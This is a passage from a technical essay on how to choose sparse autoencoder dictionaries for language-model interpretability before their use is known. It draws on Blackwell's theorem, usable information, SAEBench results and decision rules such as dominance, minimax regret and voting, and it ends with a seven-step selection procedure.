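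For example, at x = 1.5, the three neurons of the x² network give 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 2.5, whereas 1.5² is 2.25. Someone who wants to know roughly what the network does will prefer "it computes x²", but someone who has to guarantee its output to within 0.1 needs the three neurons and their weights. Neither should accept "it computes x³", because x³ is 27 at x = 3, where the network gives 9.

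## How should one choose when the use is not yet known?

Ideally, a public dictionary would serve every user at least as well as any rival, whatever the use. A theorem about comparing sources of information shows that such a dictionary rarely exists. It also shows where a dictionary's advantage over the original activation vectors must come from.

### No code beats the vector behind it

In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Suppose someone has to choose an action a whose payoff u(a, s) depends on an unknown state s, such as whether a request is harmful. Before choosing, they see a signal v. If they know exactly how signals and states go together, the best average payoff they can achieve is

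R = E_v [ max_a E[u(a, s) | v] ]

For each value of the signal, the decision maker takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and R is the average result over all values. Blackwell proved that one signal gives at least as high an R as another for every possible payoff function if and only if someone with the first signal could produce the second from it, perhaps by adding random noise. The second signal is then called a garbling of the first. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because someone with the first signal can produce the second and act as its owner would, so their R is at least as high.

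An SAE computes its code, the list of latent activations, from the activation vector alone. The code is therefore a garbling of the vector, so a user with no limits can never do better with the code than with the vector. The same is true of principal components and of readings along supervised directions. It is also true of editing, since anyone with the vector can make every change that a dictionary would allow.

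*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies Blackwell's theorem to explanations of a model's predictions, including those built from SAE latents. An explanation depends only on the model's input and prediction, so it gives no new information to an ideal reader who already has both. The paper compares explanations with inputs rather than activation vectors, but the argument also applies to activation vectors because it requires only that one signal can be computed from the other.

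The theorem also ranks some dictionaries. Raw coordinates, a full set of principal components and any other rotation of the axes all tie, because each determines the others. A typical SAE code ranks below them. For a vector from Gemma 2 2B, a code with 20 active latents gives the exact values of only 20 weighted sums of the vector's 2,304 entries, which isn't enough to recover them all. The theorem usually can't rank two SAEs, because each keeps information that the other loses.

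Even for two detectors of the same property, which one is better may depend on the user. The section on monitoring describes two detectors that both have an AUC of 0.99. Someone who must catch every harmful request should choose the one that does so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while someone who must avoid false alarms should choose the other.

Guo and colleagues describe a way to check for such conflicts when the payoffs are unknown. For a yes-or-no property, every payoff function is a combination of simple ones, each with a threshold probability at which the user switches from ignoring a case to acting on it. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well for every payoff function. This helps someone who knows which property to detect but not how serious each kind of mistake will be. The check can't be used for properties that nobody has named,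 because calculating R requires labels for the state.

### Usable information

Any advantage a dictionary has over the vector must therefore come from the user's limits. Blackwell's ideal user knows exactly how vectors relate to harmful requests, can carry out any calculation, and can easily read 2,304 numbers. A real user may have only a hundred labelled examples, little computing power for each token, or only an afternoon to read descriptions.

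Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that takes such limits into account. They give the example of an encrypted message. By the standard definition, it contains as much information as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it's almost useless. They therefore begin with a set 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the average penalty of the best method in that set:

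H_𝒱(Y | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ (probability that f gives to Y after seeing X)]

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

where H_𝒱(Y) is the uncertainty of a reader who sees nothing. If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this is the ordinary definition, and no calculation on X can increase it. With a smaller 𝒱, a calculation can increase it, as decryption does.

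The earlier example of French legal language shows how this applies to dictionaries. Suppose four kinds of text are equally common: French legal text, with vector (3, 4); other French text, with (3, 0); other legal text, with (0, 4); and text that is neither, with (0, 0). One dictionary has only units d1 for French and d2 for legal language. The other also has d3 for French legal language, and its sparsity penalty makes it represent (3, 4) as 5·d3, with d1 and d2 inactive. The reader may look at one unit and see whether it is active. The table gives the usable information in bits.

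| Question | One unit, d1 and d2 | One unit, d1, d2 and d3 | No limits, either dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text French? | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Is it French legal text? | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The d1 unit of the smaller dictionary answers the first question. In the larger dictionary, d1 fires only on French text that isn't legal, which is a quarter of all text. A text from the other three quarters still has a 1 in 3 chance of being French, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.92 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the reader gains 0.31 bits. For the second question, the ranking is reversed.

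In this example, d1 and d2 are also the raw coordinates. Adding d3 therefore raises the usable information about French legal text from 0.31 to 0.81 bits, even though the new code contains nothing that wasn't in the vector. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a feature can't create new information but can make existing information more usable. The gain also depends on the reader, since one who could look at two units could answer both questions with either dictionary.

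The definition also shows that explained variance favors a particular use. Xu and colleagues prove that if the reader makes linear predictions and the penalty is squared error, usable information equals the variance that the best linear regression explains. An SAE's decoder makes such a linear prediction, with the code as X and the whole activation vector as Y. Explained variance therefore roughly measures how useful a code is for rebuilding the entire vector linearly, with squared error as the penalty, and few people have that use in mind.

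### Do the limits actually favour dictionaries?

A good theoretical argument favors SAE latents when data are scarce. The definition assumes that the reader uses the best method in 𝒱, but a real reader has to find it from examples. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating usable information from N examples. This limit is usually proportional to 1/√N and is larger when 𝒱 is more flexible. A probe that can use only a few latents is less flexible than one that uses the whole vector, so it should need fewer labels.

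In practice, Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit on average, even though their selection procedure chose SAE probes for as many as 40 of the 113 tasks in the harder settings. SAE probes can help when data is limited, but only if their latents match the property.

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a measure that fits this kind of test, the usable information that one representation adds to another:

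I_𝒱(code → Y | vector) = H_𝒱(Y | vector) − H_𝒱(Y | vector and code)

For a reader with no limits, this is always zero. A positive value means the code helps a particular reader who could have used the vector anyway. This is a fairer test of a dictionary than measuring how much its code reveals by itself, because the vector is nearly always available too.

The best reason to expect a dictionary to help with auditing is that readers have limited attention, but they may not use the information it gives them. Guo and colleagues trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. The language model Qwen3-14B acted as the auditor and had to judge whether a model's training had included toxic comments. It saw a text and up to five of the model's most important SAE latents for that text. An ideal reader could get about 96% of the possible gain from the top three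 latents. Three latents raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 percentage points and five raised it by 4, so the auditor could not use most of the information that an ideal reader could.

### How much do rankings change between measures?

The broadest evidence comes from *SAEBench*, which trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They cover seven designs, widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 from about 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same data in the same order. The benchmark has eight main scores: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, unlearning, SCR and TPP.

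The ranking of the designs changed with the score, most clearly for Matryoshka SAEs. With an L0 below 100, they came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, but among the widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, in the usual range of L0, they were best or nearly best on five of the eight scores. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than P-annealing SAEs, which change the form of the sparsity penalty during training, but P-annealing SAEs had less absorption. The old ReLU design did worst on loss recovered, yet with a high L0 its widest SAEs were the best at sparse probing with one latent.

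Width and sparsity had mixed effects as well. The table shows the main patterns for Gemma 2 2B.

| Change | Usually better | Usually worse |
|---|---|---|
| More latents | Loss recovered, automated interpretability | Absorption and SCR, except in Matryoshka SAEs |
| Higher L0 | Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, TPP | Automated interpretability |
| Matryoshka instead of BatchTopK | Absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing | Loss recovered |

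Matryoshka SAEs won five of the eight tests, but that count overstates their advantage. Two of the five wins were on SCR and TPP, which Chanin found unreliable, and the sparse probing scores differed little between designs. The results on absorption and RAVEL still show that someone who chose by reconstruction could pick the wrong design for selective editing. However, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead when L0 was above 200, and their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. The researchers suspect that this smaller model doesn't represent professions and similar concepts well enough for the test to work.

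*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a similar gap between interpretability and steering. It ranked SAEs by both measures and found a Kendall correlation of about 0.30. Leaving aside ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, and it weakened or reversed as more latents became active.

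### One table, three choices

When no dictionary is best for everything, a sensible first step is to discard any that are dominated. A dictionary is dominated if some rival is at least as good for every use and better for at least one. Suppose three dictionaries have these invented scores, where higher is better:

| Dictionary | Monitoring | Editing | Auditing | Average | Largest regret | Average without auditing |
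|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.650 | 0.09 | 0.665 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.643 | 0.06 | 0.680 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.577 | 0.27 | 0.690 |

None of them is dominated. A is best for monitoring and auditing, and B is best for editing. C isn't the best for anything, but it beats A at editing and B at monitoring. Checking for dominance requires no weights or common scale, only agreement about which uses to include and which scores are better, but it often leaves several candidates.

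A has the higher equal-weight average. Choosing by that average is right if the three uses are equally likely and a gain of 0.01 is worth the same in each. The second condition depends on how the tests are scaled. If the editing test ran from 0 to 2, as the steering test in AxBench does, the editing scores would double and the averages would be 0.827 for A and 0.850 for B. B would then win, even though the dictionaries were the same. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) criticizes benchmarks in general for averaging scores from different tasks as if they were the same kind of quantity.

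Regret is the difference between a dictionary's score for a use and the best score available for that use. B's regret is 0.06 for monitoring, 0 for editing and 0.05 for auditing, so its largest regret is 0.06, the lowest maximum among the three dictionaries. Minimizing the largest regret therefore means choosing B. This rule suits someone who can't say how likely each use is and wants to avoid a choice that turns out badly. It still requires scores on a common scale. Doubling the monitoring scores would raise B's largest regret to 0.12 and leave A's at 0.09, so A would be chosen instead.

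Adding a dictionary that the rule rejects can also change which of the others it chooses. Suppose D scores 0.50, 0.40 and 0.75. The rule would reject D because its largest regret would be 0.30. But D would raise the best auditing score to 0.75, which would increase A's largest regret to 0.13 and B's to 0.18, so the rule would choose A instead of B.

If auditing turns out not to matter, C has both the highest average score on the other two uses and the smallest worst-case regret. But if monitoring and editing have equal weights, C has the highest average only until auditing reaches about 4% of the total weight. B then has the highest average until about 23%, and A does after that. Leaving a use off the list is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the list of uses may matter more than the choice of rule.

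### Can voting avoid the problem of scales?

Ranking the dictionaries within each use and then taking a majority vote avoids comparing scores across uses. In the example, A beats both B and C for two of the three uses, so A would win. But voting ignores the size of each difference, so C's lead of 0.04 over B in monitoring counts as much as B's lead of 0.22 over C in auditing.

Arrow's impossibility theorem also limits voting. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always produce a complete, consistent ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it compares any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, and it doesn't simply copy one voter. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmarks usually aim for a complete ranking despite this theorem, and proposes partial rankings, which leave some pairs unranked.

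The theorem does not apply if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each measure has one best point and falls away on both sides. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies when a benchmark's candidates meet this condition. Dictionaries that differ only in L0 might come close. Suppose three uses have their best L0 at 40, 100 and 400. The dictionary with an L0 of 100 then beats any sparser one for the second and third uses, and any denser one for the first and second, so it wins every majority vote. SAEBench similarly suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. Dictionaries A, B and C don't fit this pattern in any order, because each comes last for one use and the middle candidate on such a line never would.

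SAEBench does not combine its eight scores into one, because any weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. This is reasonable for a benchmark whose users have different aims. But a particular user still has to choose a dictionary, and can at least state their weights and check how far the weights would have to change to change which one they choose.

They may also be able to keep more than one dictionary. With both A and B, they could wait until the use was known and then pick the better one, which would give 0.80, 0.62 and 0.62, the best score in every column. Adding C to this pair would not help, even though C is undominated. Someone who can keep two dictionaries should therefore look for the best pair, which may not be the two with the best individual averages.

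### Noise and the number of uses

Small measurement errors can change which dictionaries are undominated. Suppose differences below 0.05 are too small to trust. C's 0.04 lead over B in monitoring and B's 0.02 lead over C in editing would then count as ties. B's lead in auditing is much larger, so B would now dominate C. A has the best average by 0.007, which would also count as a tie.

Ignoring noise makes it harder to eliminate any dictionary, especially when there are many scores. If two dictionaries are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the probability that one beats the other on all m independent scores is 2 × (½)^m. With eight scores that is 1 in 128, so neither dictionary would dominate the other in nearly all cases. A long list of noisy scores can therefore make it look as if every dictionary has its own strengths. Chanin found that scores rank similar SAEs almost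 independently, as we would expect if the differences were noise.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps use these results to choose a dictionary, or a small set of them, before anyone knows its use.

1. List the plausible uses and choose a test for each. For monitoring, this could be recall at a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar text, and for auditing, the share of hidden problems that an auditor finds. Tests that stand in for the same use should share its weight, or a use with five tests will count five times. Anyone who plans to use weights should write them down before seeing the scores.

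2. Include simple candidates. Raw coordinates show what is possible without a dictionary, and MLP neurons come free with the model. SAEBench found that SAE latents had much higher interpretability scores than either, but the circuit comparisons found that neurons did about as well, so dropping neurons because of one score would be a mistake. Supervised directions show what labels can achieve for the uses that have them. In SAEBench, a supervised method scored 0.87 on RAVEL, while the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit scored 0.71.

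3. Include frozen baselines, since a test may reward a dictionary for something other than what it learned. Explanations for people have the same problem. In a study of fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting the words that mattered to a model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7.

4. Train every learned candidate at several levels of sparsity and from several random seeds. SAEBench recommends comparing designs over an L0 of 20 to 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. Training methods matter too. In an early version of *SAEBench*, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After the researchers improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most, and the researchers think the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

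5. Treat differences smaller than the noise as ties, and discard the dictionaries that are still dominated. A tie here means only that the test couldn't separate two dictionaries, so a close decision may justify more seeds or a larger test.

6. Report all the undominated dictionaries with their scores and costs. If a single recommendation is necessary, state the rule behind it and the changes in weights or scales that would reverse it. The costs include training, storage, the computing power needed for each token, and the time people spend on descriptions. The evaluation itself is fairly cheap. On one consumer graphics card, all of SAEBench's tests took about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents, after two and a half hours of preparation that the researchers could reuse for other SAEs.

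7. Keep the original activation vectors, or whatever is necessary to recompute them. By Blackwell's theorem, the vectors are at least as good as any code for every future use, apart from the work of processing them. At 16 bits per entry, one layer of Gemma 2 2B produces 4,608 bytes per token, or 4.6 terabytes for a billion tokens. The codes of an SAE with 20 active latents would take about 55 gigabytes, at the 440 bits per token calculated earlier. Storing the text as token numbers takes only about 4 gigabytes and, with the exact version of the model, allows someone to recompute the vectors at any layer. Privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep either the text or the vectors. But someone who has kept only the codes can't fit a new dictionary to the information that the old one left out.
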